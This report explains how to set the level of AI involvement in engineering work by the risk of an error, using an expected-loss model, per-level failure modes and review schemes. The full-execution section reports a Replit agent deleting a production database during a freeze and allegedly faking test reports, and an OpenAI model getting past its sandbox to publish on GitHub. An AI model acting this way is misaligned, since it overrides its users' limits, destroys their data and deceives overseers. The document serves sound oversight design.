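# Choosing how much engineering work to hand to AI, by the risk of an error

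## The four levels of AI involvement and the parts of risk

Engineers use AI systems, chiefly large language models (programs that produce text and computer code in reply to a written request), for work that ranges from tidying the wording of a specification to changing a product's software without asking anyone first. An organisation that adopts such a system has to settle how much of each task the AI does and whether a person must approve the result before it takes effect. The word "level" stands here for the answer to both. Four levels cover most of current practice:

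- **Assistance:** the AI improves or explains work that a human is doing.
- **Suggestion:** the AI proposes options or changes, and a human approves each one before using it.
- **Generation:** the AI produces a whole piece of work, such as a program change or a set of tests, which a human then reviews.
- **Full execution:** the AI acts, and its output takes effect with no human approval beforehand.

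People disagree about how to choose among the four levels of AI involvement. Some go by the harm an error could do, and others fix a percentage split between human and machine. Some want a human to review everything, and others would drop human review altogether. Comparing these views requires a common description of the levels and an account of what makes up the risk.

### One task at four levels

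The levels differ in who starts the work, who decides that the result will be used, and when a human looks at it. A change in one of these does not always change the others. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) describes separate permissions for carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller tasks, starting a new one, and rearranging who works with whom, so an AI may be allowed to do a task but not to start one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user, treats autonomy as a design decision, so a more capable AI does not have to work at a higher level.

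Suppose drivers of an electric car complain of a jolt at low speed. It comes when the car switches from motor braking to its friction brakes. A few dozen lines of control software determine when that switch happens and how quickly, and an engineer has to change them.

A car's software is written as text files, and the team keeps one agreed version of them in a shared store called the repository. To change the software, an engineer normally edits a copy and submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the agreed version. The pull request shows the old and new lines, like tracked changes in a document, and usually triggers automated tests. In code review, someone other than the author then reads the change, asks for corrections if needed, and approves or rejects it. After approval, the team merges the change into the agreed version, and everyone builds on it from then on.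 The change reaches cars only when the manufacturer later releases a new version of the software.

At the assistance level, the engineer writes the new code herself. She may ask the AI to explain an unfamiliar function or reword a muddled comment. The AI acts only when she asks, and she sees every character as it is added to the code.

At the suggestion level, the AI goes beyond what she gave it. It might propose several ways of smoothing the changeover, or a different threshold speed, and she accepts or rejects each proposal before anything enters the file. Its proposals may be useful because she had not thought of them, but they can also introduce mistakes she would not have made.

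With generation, she hands over the whole change. She describes the complaint, and an agent (an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as editing files and running programs) finds the relevant files, edits them, writes and runs new tests, and opens a pull request. A human reviews the finished work before it is merged. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (Mersch, Johns and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at Vaadin, a Finnish company that makes tools for building web applications. Developers had the coding agent Claude Code write a change, read and revised it themselves, and then passed it to the repository's owners for another review. By March 2026 the company had tracked 230 AI-assisted pull requests and merged 219 of them. That acceptance rate is high, but it doesn't show how many errors remained in the merged changes.

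With full execution, an agent that monitors data from the cars might detect the jolt, write and test the change, merge it and send the new version to the vehicles. An engineer might read a log entry the next morning. It is also full execution if an engineer requests the change and the agent ships it without anyone's approval.

### How published schemes line up

These four levels closely follow a scheme in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) for systems engineering, the design of products that combine many kinds of parts. *Levels of Automated Code Generation (LACG)* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses six levels, L0 to L5, for writing software. The table's wording of L1 to L5 follows the summary in *Levels of automated code development* by Miroslaw Staron, a professor of software engineering. *An LLM-enabled Multi-Agent Autonomous Mechatronics Design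 Framework* (Wang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) grades the design of machines that combine mechanical parts, electronics and control. The table leaves out the levels at which AI has no part.

| Level | Otten and colleagues: systems engineering | Chen and colleagues: code generation | Wang and colleagues: mechatronics design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | 0 Assisted | L1 Assisted Generation | 1 Assisted Automation |
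| Suggestion | 1 Guided | L2 Partial Generation | 1 Assisted Automation |
| Generation | 2 Supervised | L3 Conditional Automation | 2 Semi-Autonomous, 3 Highly Autonomous |
| Full execution | 3 Fully Automated | L4 High Automation, L5 Full Automation | 4 Fully Autonomous |

The rows match only roughly. L1 covers tools that complete a line as the programmer types, but each completion is also a proposal the programmer can accept or reject, so L1 fits both assistance and suggestion. L2 covers whole functions that a human fits into the program and checks, but producing a long enough function amounts to generation.

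Generation and Supervised are harder to match. Otten and colleagues have humans monitor the process and intervene when necessary, which is a weaker condition than approval because a person who only monitors the output may let it through without deciding to. A team that works this way is closer to full execution than the word "supervised" suggests.

Chen and colleagues instead draw their upper border according to who has to recover when something goes wrong. Three independent raters classified 30 configurations of current coding tools, and the final count was six at L1, nine at L2, fifteen at L3 and none at L4 or L5. The raters worked from the vendors' public documentation and did not run the tools, so the count does not measure what the tools can do. It also does not rule out full execution in practice, because a team can let an L3 tool merge its own changes unread and still have to clean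 up after it.

For engineering design, Altavilla and Blanco (2020), in *Are AI tools going to be the new designers?*, separate setting a task's objectives from carrying it out, and grade each of four activities: generating, evaluating, modifying and selecting a design. At one of their levels, the computer sets the limits within which the designer works. None of the four levels in this report describes that case, which may matter more in mechanical design than in programming.

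All of these schemes grade a use of AI, and one team will normally have several uses running at once. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a language model for mathematics and search, rates the project's own research tasks on a five-step scale. It puts experimentation and deployment at the second-highest step, the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms two steps lower, and seven other tasks in between. In the mechatronics project, Wang and colleagues had agents design a small boat for sampling water. The simulation agent ran a simple propeller analysis by itself but needed substantial help from experts to set up the more realistic turbulent-flow analysis. Mersch and colleagues note that software engineers commonly change level within one working session.

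Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, goes further and rejects a single ladder of levels. Tan split the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing, into 17 units of work and gave each its own arrangement. In some units, the AI offered labelled advice and an authorised person produced the result. In others, the AI wrote a draft, which counted only once a named person had accepted it. Established calculation tools were still used for the units they already handled well. One AI-written file, the program that defines the spar's geometry, entered the analysis because it passed 23 automatic checks, while a person judged separately whether the geometry made engineering sense. The file needed no human approval to pass the automatic checks, which puts this step close to full execution, even though its output was checked in both ways. The level of AI involvement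 therefore does not determine how likely a person or an automatic check is to find an error, so the model of risk below needs a separate factor for that.

### Where the idea of levels came from

The ten-level scale for dividing work between a human and a computer goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It runs from a human who makes and carries out every decision to a computer that acts alone and need not inform the human. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, at level 5 it carries out an option if the human approves, and at level 7 it acts first and then has to report. In *Cross-Functional AI Task Forces (X-FAITs) for AI Transformation of Software Organizations* (2025), Gren and Feldt applied the scale to software organisations and placed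 generative AI mostly between levels 3 and 7. They call for stricter controls particularly above level 5, where full execution begins without prior human approval.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the single scale into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For instance, an agent might diagnose the jolt in the car by itself while a human chooses the fix. The paper's criteria for deciding how far to automate already included how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a decision could be.

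The best-known version comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. Its driving levels run from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Otten and colleagues took inspiration from these levels. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) matches software work to them level by level. Autocomplete corresponds to cruise control, and agents that turn a technical goal into a plan of changes correspond to a car that drives itself while the driver stands ready. Dan Shapiro's levels of AI-assisted programming, which Willison (2026) reported in *The Five Levels*, follow the same model and end in a "dark factory".

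The comparison with driving is partly misleading because a driver supervising a car has to step in within seconds, while a reviewer can leave a pull request open all afternoon and nothing happens in the meantime. Unlike full execution, generation allows this pause, so it should be safer than the equivalent level of driving automation if reviewers use the time.

How people behave at a given level is disputed. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that existing models of levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems. A level defines who does what, but it is a poor guide to how attentive the reviewer will be.

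### A simple model of expected loss

One multiplication can hold the parts of the risk:

**expected loss = number of tasks × error rate × (1 − detection probability) × loss per undetected error**

The *number of tasks* is how many pieces of work the AI does at a given level over a period such as a year. The *error rate* is the share of them that contain an error before any check. *Detection probability* is the chance that a person or an automated check finds an error before it does harm, so one minus this probability is the share of errors that go undetected. The *loss per undetected error* is the severity, or how much harm an error does if it isn't corrected. It can be measured in money, hours of rework or injuries, as long as the unit stays the same.

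Some invented figures show how the factors combine. An AI generates 200 changes to braking software in a year, 10% of them contain an error, human review and tests together find 80% of the errors, and each missed error costs 5,000 euros on average. Of the 20 errors, 4 get through, for an expected loss of 20,000 euros. If the company then moves to full execution, agents start work by themselves and produce 1,000 changes a year. Without human review, the automated tests find only half of the 100 errors, so 50 get through and the expected loss rises to 250,000 euros. A model with half the error rate would reduce this to 125,000 euros, still more than six times the original loss.

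The formula uses the probability that a check misses an error, so small differences in detection matter a lot near the top of the range. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the loss because the share of errors missed rises from 2% to 4%. A check can also catch every error by rejecting every output. To prevent this in statistical checks, Tan requires both a limit on the share of errors among accepted outputs and a minimum share of outputs accepted. If the reviewers in the example reject no correct changes, they accept 184 of the 200, and 4 of those 184 (about 2.2%) are wrong.

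A change of level alters the first three factors.

The error rate tends to rise as the AI takes on larger pieces of work with less guidance. Mersch and colleagues report a survey at Siemens that suggests this. Among 405 responses from volunteers who used Claude Code on industrial software, 73.3% were positive about how well it understood large codebases, 62.2% about its suggestions for restructuring them, and 58.8% about how it carried out such changes. The survey measured opinions rather than errors and covered only software, so applying the pattern to circuit boards or load calculations would be a guess.

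Error detection changes with the level of AI involvement because the human checks the work at a different time and has a different amount to check. An engineer who writes her own code already understands it, while a reviewer has to reconstruct what an agent did. The human factors standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires users to have an active role at any level of automation, on the grounds that people can't stay aware of a system passively. Approval doesn't prove that the reviewer would have caught an error, since, as Tan puts it, human authority does not imply human correctness.

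Volume grows because agents work fast and in parallel. Hassan and colleagues attribute hundreds of thousands of merged pull requests to coding agents, and warn that checking at this scale can overwhelm developers. A rise in volume can therefore reduce detection. The formula doesn't include this link, so anyone who uses it has to estimate the factors together for the level they are considering.

The loss per undetected error mostly stays the same. A wrong threshold in the braking software does the same harm whether a person or an agent wrote it. The exception is reversibility, or whether someone can undo an action without lasting harm. Otten and colleagues include this in their lowest class of impact, which covers "minimal or reversible consequences". An engineer can revert a merged change in minutes. But if the new level lets the agent send the change straight to cars on the road, the same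 mistake may cause a collision before anyone can withdraw it, so the loss per error rises as well. A company can give an agent full execution and still keep the loss small if the agent works inside a simulator or on a disposable copy of the data.

Most of this will be familiar to safety engineers. Standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the electronics of road vehicles, commonly assess a risk by its severity, how far a human can still control the situation, and how often the situation arises (exposure). Otten and colleagues connect these with the impact of an AI error, the AI's level of autonomy and the scale of its use, and combine impact and autonomy in a risk matrix. These three factors correspond roughly to loss, detection and number of tasks in the formula. Their framework has no counterpart to the error rate, and they acknowledge that it does not yet offer a way to measure how mature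 an AI application is. A team that wants to use the formula has to get the error rate from its own records.

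## How each level fails

The expected loss formula treats all errors alike, but each level of AI involvement tends to produce its own kind of error. The level also affects who can notice the error and whether anyone can still undo it by then.

| Level | Typical error | Who can catch it, and when | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | A false explanation or figure goes into the engineer's own work | The engineer, while she writes; later, a reviewer with no reason to suspect an AI error | Easily, but only if someone happens to find it |
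| Suggestion | The engineer picks the best of a poor set of options, or approves a bad one out of habit | The engineer, at the moment she chooses | Yes, until other work depends on the choice |
| Generation | The work passes its tests but is wrong | A reviewer, before the merge | Usually, until a release reaches users |
| Full execution | A harmful action takes effect | An automatic control, before or during the action; people only afterwards | It depends on the action |

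Nearly all the evidence on these failures comes from software. The same errors seem likely in other engineering, where they may cost more to undo. Once a supplier has cut a mould, for example, the team can't revert it as it would a line of code.

### Assistance: a false statement under the engineer's name

Suppose the engineer working on the car's jolt asks the AI what an unfamiliar function does. The AI says the function returns the speed in kilometres per hour, but it returns metres per second. She sets her new threshold in kilometres per hour. The repository records her as the author of that line, and nothing in the pull request shows that she based the number on an AI's explanation. A reviewer who reads an agent's code with suspicion may let this line pass because an experienced colleague wrote it.

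The mistake takes a minute to correct once someone finds it, but finding it is harder. If the tool later turns out to get units wrong often, the team can't list the lines that engineers wrote after reading a wrong answer, although it can list the pull requests that agents opened.

The obvious safeguard is to compare the AI's explanation with the documentation, but practitioners don't seem to do this often. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey and interview study, 78.1% of survey respondents used AI to explain code. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees said they built up their own understanding before delegating unfamiliar work. Fifteen asked the AI for explanations and only six consulted documentation or other references, so many of them would be judging the AI's work with knowledge that also came from an AI.

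### Whether AI use weakens skills

Engineers may also lose skills that they stop using. In the same survey, 73.7% of respondents named over-dependence on AI tools as a problem and 64.2% named skill degradation. These are opinions, and *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a warning by Joyner and colleagues that AI assistants may impair skills in ways that users can't detect in themselves.

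An experiment avoids that problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the complete solution on request. The other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

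The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the unaided group 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI developer where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect for such a short session. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Six people in the unaided group but only three in the AI group had a perfect score on an earlier test of the underlying concepts, which may have contributed to the gap in quiz scores.

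Debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why, showed the largest gap. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the unaided group ran into more errors and had to resolve them. If they are right, the effect extends beyond assistance, because a junior engineer who skips this practice today will be reviewing generated code in a few years, and her chance of catching errors will depend on debugging skills she didn't acquire.

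How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. Seven participants who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the unaided group. Four who relied on the AI to debug or verify their code averaged 24%, the lowest score of any group, and were also the slowest. This report counts both uses as assistance. Four participants who had the AI write everything averaged 39%, but two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the AI, so the scores can't show that one habit causes better learning than another. They do make it doubtful that an "assistance only" rule would protect skills by itself.

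The experiment measured skills that failed to form, minutes after the task, rather than the loss of skills people already had. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring that loss. In an experiment with 354 people, some had GPT-5 available for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. On those three, they did worse and persisted less than people who had worked alone throughout. Most adults have learned fractions, so this was not a new skill, but the effect appeared within one sitting and may fade just as quickly.

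The best data on experienced professionals come from medicine, and they conflict. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such evidence, reports that the doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. But the doctors and patients were not randomly assigned. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports several objections from other researchers, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

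Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial can't rule out a modest decline, and most of these doctors had used the AI for only 100 to 300 examinations. Still, it is evidence against the idea that experts lose their skill within months.

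*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds only industry usage data and self-reports for software engineers, and calls causal evidence "pending". A company therefore has good reason to worry about how its junior engineers learn, but less reason to expect its senior engineers to forget their skills.

### Suggestion: a narrow choice and a quick approval

At the suggestion level, the engineer sees every proposal before she uses it, so in principle she can reject all the bad ones, but she may miss a better option that nobody proposed. Suppose the AI offers three ways of smoothing the changeover, all of which adjust the threshold speed. She may compare them carefully and choose the best, when the real remedy might be to build up the friction brakes' pressure more slowly. The chosen change works reasonably well, so no test fails, and the reviewer sees only that change.

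There is little evidence that this happens in engineering teams. In *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (2026), members of software teams described prompting an AI together during discussions and using its output as a shared reference point for decisions. They also said they used AI mainly for implementation and remained responsible for evaluating its output. A shared reference point could narrow a discussion or give it a starting point, and the interviews don't show which happened. An engineer can guard against narrowing by writing down her own solution before looking at the AI's.

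*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* summarises a study in which Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted the biases in developers' work with language models into 15 categories and classed 48.8% of programmers' actions as biased. That figure depends on what the researchers counted as a bias, and it doesn't show how often a biased action led to a worse program.

The other danger is that approval becomes a habit. An engineer who has approved forty good proposals in a row has little reason to read the forty-first closely. She may be right to skim it if errors are rare and do little harm, but her approval is then weak evidence that the proposal is correct.

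In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) recorded how people approve AI edits when nobody tells them how to. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half worked with an agent that proposed edits to their files. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students later answered questions about their own code.

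The students with the agent could accept its edits file by file or all at once, reject them, or rewrite them. Typing the next request also accepted any pending edits. About half of their recorded responses were a single click on "Accept All", and 14% were approvals of individual files. The seven students who approved file by file at least some of the time answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 66% for those who used "Accept All" and 62% for those who let edits through automatically. Those seven had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand, so the careful approvals may explain only part of the difference.

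The study took each student about two hours, which is too short to show a habit forming. It does show how small the difference between levels is within one tool. A student who reads and approves each edit is working at the suggestion level. If she types the next request without reading the edits, they take effect without her approval. That is full execution, though in a practice project where a mistake does no harm.

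### Generation: work that passes its tests and is still wrong

A generated change normally arrives with passing tests, which show only that the program does what the tests check. If the agent misunderstood the request, the tests may contain the same mistake and pass anyway.

Suppose the engineer asks for code that switches the car to friction brakes "below 12", meaning kilometres per hour, and the agent takes it as metres per second, or about 43 km/h. The agent writes the code with that threshold, then writes a test that simulates a car at 11 metres per second and expects friction braking. The test passes because it contains the same error as the code. A hundred more tests based on the same reading would pass too.

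Shared errors of this kind lower the detection probability. In the earlier example, 20 of the 200 changes contain an error, and independent tests that find half of the errors would catch 10. If 6 of the 20 errors come from a misreading that the tests repeat, the tests miss all 6 and find half of the other 14. They then catch only 7 errors, and the detection probability drops from 50% to 35%. These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, someone who knows the requirement should write at least some of the expected results without looking at the generated code.

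*Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) lists invented unit tests (tests of one small part of a program) and made-up data among the known failures of language models that write code. A reviewer who sees only that the tests passed can't tell an invented result from a real one, so the tests should run on a system that the agent can't alter.

Other errors escape because nobody thought to test for them. Security flaws are the usual example, since a program can do everything its users ask and still let an intruder in. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites work by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive situations had vulnerabilities. That was an early version of Copilot, and the rate for current models may be quite different. But tests of a program's ordinary functions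 would miss such a flaw whichever model wrote it.

When the tests miss an error, the engineer who submits the change may still find it, but at this level she may not understand the change. Balepur and colleagues found that students who used the agent built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Even those who approved edits file by file scored below the chatbot users' average.

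This lack of understanding put the agent users at a disadvantage when both groups then had to extend their games with only the chatbot to help, adding a new way to win and a reset button. The agent users did about as well as the others, although they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. However, the experiment found no clear deficit on questions about what would happen if someone changed a given piece of code, which is close to what a reviewer has to predict. The participants were students with a small project and an older model, GPT-4.1, so the size of the effect in a professional team is uncertain.

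Professionals report something similar. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 64.2% of respondents named reduced understanding of generated code as a problem. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of how developers experience work with and without AI, suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant to them, as writing code already has.

If the submitter can't explain the change, the reviewer loses a source of information. A reviewer who asks why the threshold is 12 would normally hear the reason or discover that there wasn't one. When the submitter has to pass the question to the agent, the agent may give a plausible explanation for the wrong value. The team can still reject or revert the change until a release reaches the cars.

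### Full execution: the action comes before the check

With full execution, only an automatic control can stop an error before it has an effect. In two well-documented cases, that control was missing or failed.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. According to SaaStr, it contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

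What an agent can access determines its real level, regardless of its instructions. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval, so in this report's terms he wanted suggestions. But the agent had direct access to the production database while it was developing the application, and the freeze did not remove that access.

Separating the two databases would have protected the live data even if the agent had issued the same command. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced this separation, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent only plans. According to Replit's documentation, the published application now uses one database and the editor another. Navneet and Chandra add that the agent had more permissions than it needed and that no human had to approve critical operations.

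Masad publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Lemkin also alleged, in posts quoted by NDTV, that it had produced fake data and false test reports to cover up faults. The agent's messages, including one about having "panicked", are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a fluent account of a failure without any record of its cause. Navneet and Chandra warn that such human-sounding phrases may also lead developers to trust a tool too much.

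A technical barrier failed at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, the company had it work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have blocked outside access. The company told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules asked entrants to open a pull request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the contest's rules. After about an hour, it got past the sandbox's restrictions and published its result on GitHub.

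A sound sandbox would have prevented this. Someone might also have prevented it by noticing beforehand that the two sets of instructions conflicted. There was also time to intervene during the hour, but a control that checks each action separately can miss what a long series of actions is leading to. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that tracks the whole session and can halt it.

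OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which timed out before it took effect. The same command could have caused an outage on a machine running a live service, so the mild outcome was partly due to luck and to where the model was working.

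OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by a competing company's model. Publishing a training method proved harder to undo than deleting a company's database, though the deletion sounds far worse. Lemkin got his data back, but OpenAI could not make its result private again.

Liu and colleagues allow for this in their scheme for rating agents. They score each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how far its access reaches, how widely it could do harm and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier. An agent that scores 3 on reversibility and 1 on everything else would count as low risk if rated only by its average, which is about 1.17.

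## Setting the level by the severity of an error

Liu and colleagues apply a strict form of the common view that the more harm an uncorrected error could do, the less an AI should do without a human's approval. A car maker that takes this view might let an agent tidy log messages by itself but have an engineer approve every change to the braking software.

### Why equal review is a poor use of attention

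Reviewers have limited time, and most of the work they check can do little harm. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta submit tens of thousands of changes a day, and that about two in a thousand cause an outage. If reviewers read 10,000 such changes with equal care, about 9,980 of those reviews prevent no outage, though they may improve the code in other ways. The 20 or so harmful changes get no more attention than the rest.

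Meta has a language model score each finished change for the risk of an outage. When the company holds back the riskiest 10% for extra checks, it catches over 40% of the changes that cause outages. In the example of 10,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, about 8 harmful changes would be among the 1,000 held back and the other 12 among the remaining 9,000. A change that is held back is therefore about six times as likely to be harmful as one that isn't. Meta used to ban all changes during busy periods such as the holiday season, but has recently moved from these bans towards risk scores.

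The following example uses invented figures to show how much a team could gain. Suppose the team has 100 hours a year to check 1,000 generated changes. Of these, 100 affect braking, where a missed error costs 50,000 euros, and 900 affect things like log messages, where a missed error costs 100 euros. In each group, 5% of the changes contain an error. A reviewer finds half of the errors if she spends six minutes on each change, and 90% if she spends an hour.

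| | Six minutes on every change | An hour on each braking change, nothing on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Missed braking errors | 2.5 of 5 | 0.5 of 5 |
| Missed minor errors | 22.5 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Expected loss | 127,250 euros | 29,500 euros |

The team misses twice as many minor errors but still reduces its loss by more than three quarters.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta uses that can merge a code change before any human has read it. By default, a change written by a human qualifies only if its risk score is among the lowest 5%. For AI-written changes, the limit is typically the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% for types of task with a good record. Most changes must also pass fixed rules and a review by a language model. Code that falls under US financial reporting law always goes to a human reviewer.

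RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The merged changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them at one third of the rate. These figures are good evidence that Meta can identify low-risk changes, but weaker evidence that skipping human review did no harm, because Meta chose these changes for their low risk and few would have caused incidents either way.

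People don't seem to ration their attention this way on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as editing a file. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If anything, one would want more human involvement in the harder work, although complex work isn't always dangerous and approving every step of a long task is impractical.

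Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, so a strict rule for those alone might add little work. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions without access to any human checks done elsewhere.

### A matrix of autonomy and impact

Otten and colleagues turn this view into a grid. The columns are their four autonomy levels, from Assisted to Fully Automated, and the rows are three levels of impact, their term for severity. An AI output has low impact if its consequences are minimal or reversible. It has medium impact if it affects the product indirectly and a mistake can spread into later steps. It has high impact if it directly shapes the product's design or behaviour, or involves sensitive or legally relevant data.

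A grid needs both dimensions because autonomy and possible harm often differ. On Anthropic's ten-point scales, agents that monitored the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Agents that moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk, though some of these actions may have been simulated. Navneet and Chandra also want controls to depend on both autonomy and possible harm, but they sort AI behaviour into a single list: suggestive, generative, autonomous and destructive. These categories overlap because an AI can either suggest or run a destructive command.

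In the matrix, risk increases with both autonomy and impact. Otten and colleagues divide this risk into four classes.

| Risk class | Typical use | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low autonomy and low impact, such as help with documentation | Normal quality management, with a human checking that the output is plausible |
| Low | Moderate autonomy or limited impact, such as checking requirements for consistency | Continuous monitoring, and explanations of how the AI reached its output |
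| Medium | Medium to high autonomy and moderate to high impact, such as writing requirements or deriving test cases | Validation before the tool goes into use, explanations, and a human who confirms that the output is correct |
| High | High autonomy over critical or safety-relevant parts of the system | Comprehensive validation, a fallback if the AI fails, technical limits on its actions, and human oversight that remains possible at all times |

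For the high class, they also recommend a process like the one used to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

One of the two examples Otten and colleagues work through is a tool that checks requirements, the statements of what a product must do. "The car shall brake smoothly at low speed" is a poor requirement because nobody can test it without a figure for "smoothly" or "low". The tool flags such faults and proposes better wording. It counts as Guided, which corresponds to the suggestion level, because the engineer has to approve every change. Its impact is medium because later design decisions depend on the requirements. Given the Guided level and the medium impact, they rate the tool as low risk.

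The other is a system that decides whether a particular law applies to a situation described by a user with little legal knowledge. The user can't judge the answer and nobody else checks it, so the system is Fully Automated. If it wrongly concludes that the law doesn't apply, the company may break that law and lose money or damage its reputation. The impact and the risk are both high. Otten and colleagues add that a legal expert may need to check the answers before anyone acts on them.

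Adding the expert lowers the autonomy without changing the impact. A team can use the matrix the same way to choose a level for a new task. The team first estimates the impact by considering what would happen if the output were wrong and nobody noticed. It then decides which risk class it can accept and chooses the highest level of AI involvement within that class. The team should settle the impact before discussing levels, because otherwise it may be tempted to lower its estimate to get the level it wants.

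Suppose the car maker accepts no more than low risk in its requirements work, where the impact is medium. An AI that suggests new wording, as the checker did, stays within that limit. Writing whole sets of requirements would put the AI at the generation level, and Otten and colleagues list automated requirement generation as an example of medium risk. The team therefore stops at suggestion. It could move to generation if it accepted medium risk and carried out the controls for that class.

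Otten and colleagues have not validated the matrix and say it needs further research. Their two examples illustrate how to classify a tool but don't include data on how often either tool was wrong.

They also assume that user approval catches the tool's errors. They justify the requirements checker's low rating partly by stating that "potential deviations are detected immediately" because the user remains in charge. In the formula for expected loss, that would be a detection probability of 100%. If the engineer noticed only 80% of the wrong proposals, the other 20% would enter the specification. Approval also can't catch a bad requirement that the tool misses, because there is no proposal for the engineer to review.

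The legal example has a similar problem. If the company added a button that required the same user to approve each answer, the system would count as Guided and fall into a lower risk class, but the user would be no better at spotting a wrong answer. A team using the matrix should therefore count an approval only if the person giving it could realistically catch the error.

### Kang's decision rule for bank software

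A person has to decide where each use of AI belongs in the matrix, which isn't practical when agents take on hundreds of tasks a day. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) proposes a rule that a program can apply to each task before an agent starts it.

The rule is for regulated industries, and Kang illustrates it with a fictional bank. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI requires human participation or oversight when banks use AI for "strategic functions". These include approving credit, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals and transfers. Kang extends the requirement to code that an agent writes for these functions.

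The program rates four features of a task:

| Feature | What it describes | Ratings, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory impact | Whether the code affects a function for which the regulator requires human oversight | Strategic, non-strategic |
| Customer proximity | How directly the code affects customers | Direct, indirect, internal |
| Reversibility | Whether the bank can undo the change without harming customers | Irreversible, partial, full |
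| Data sensitivity | What data the agent works with | Personal, business, public |

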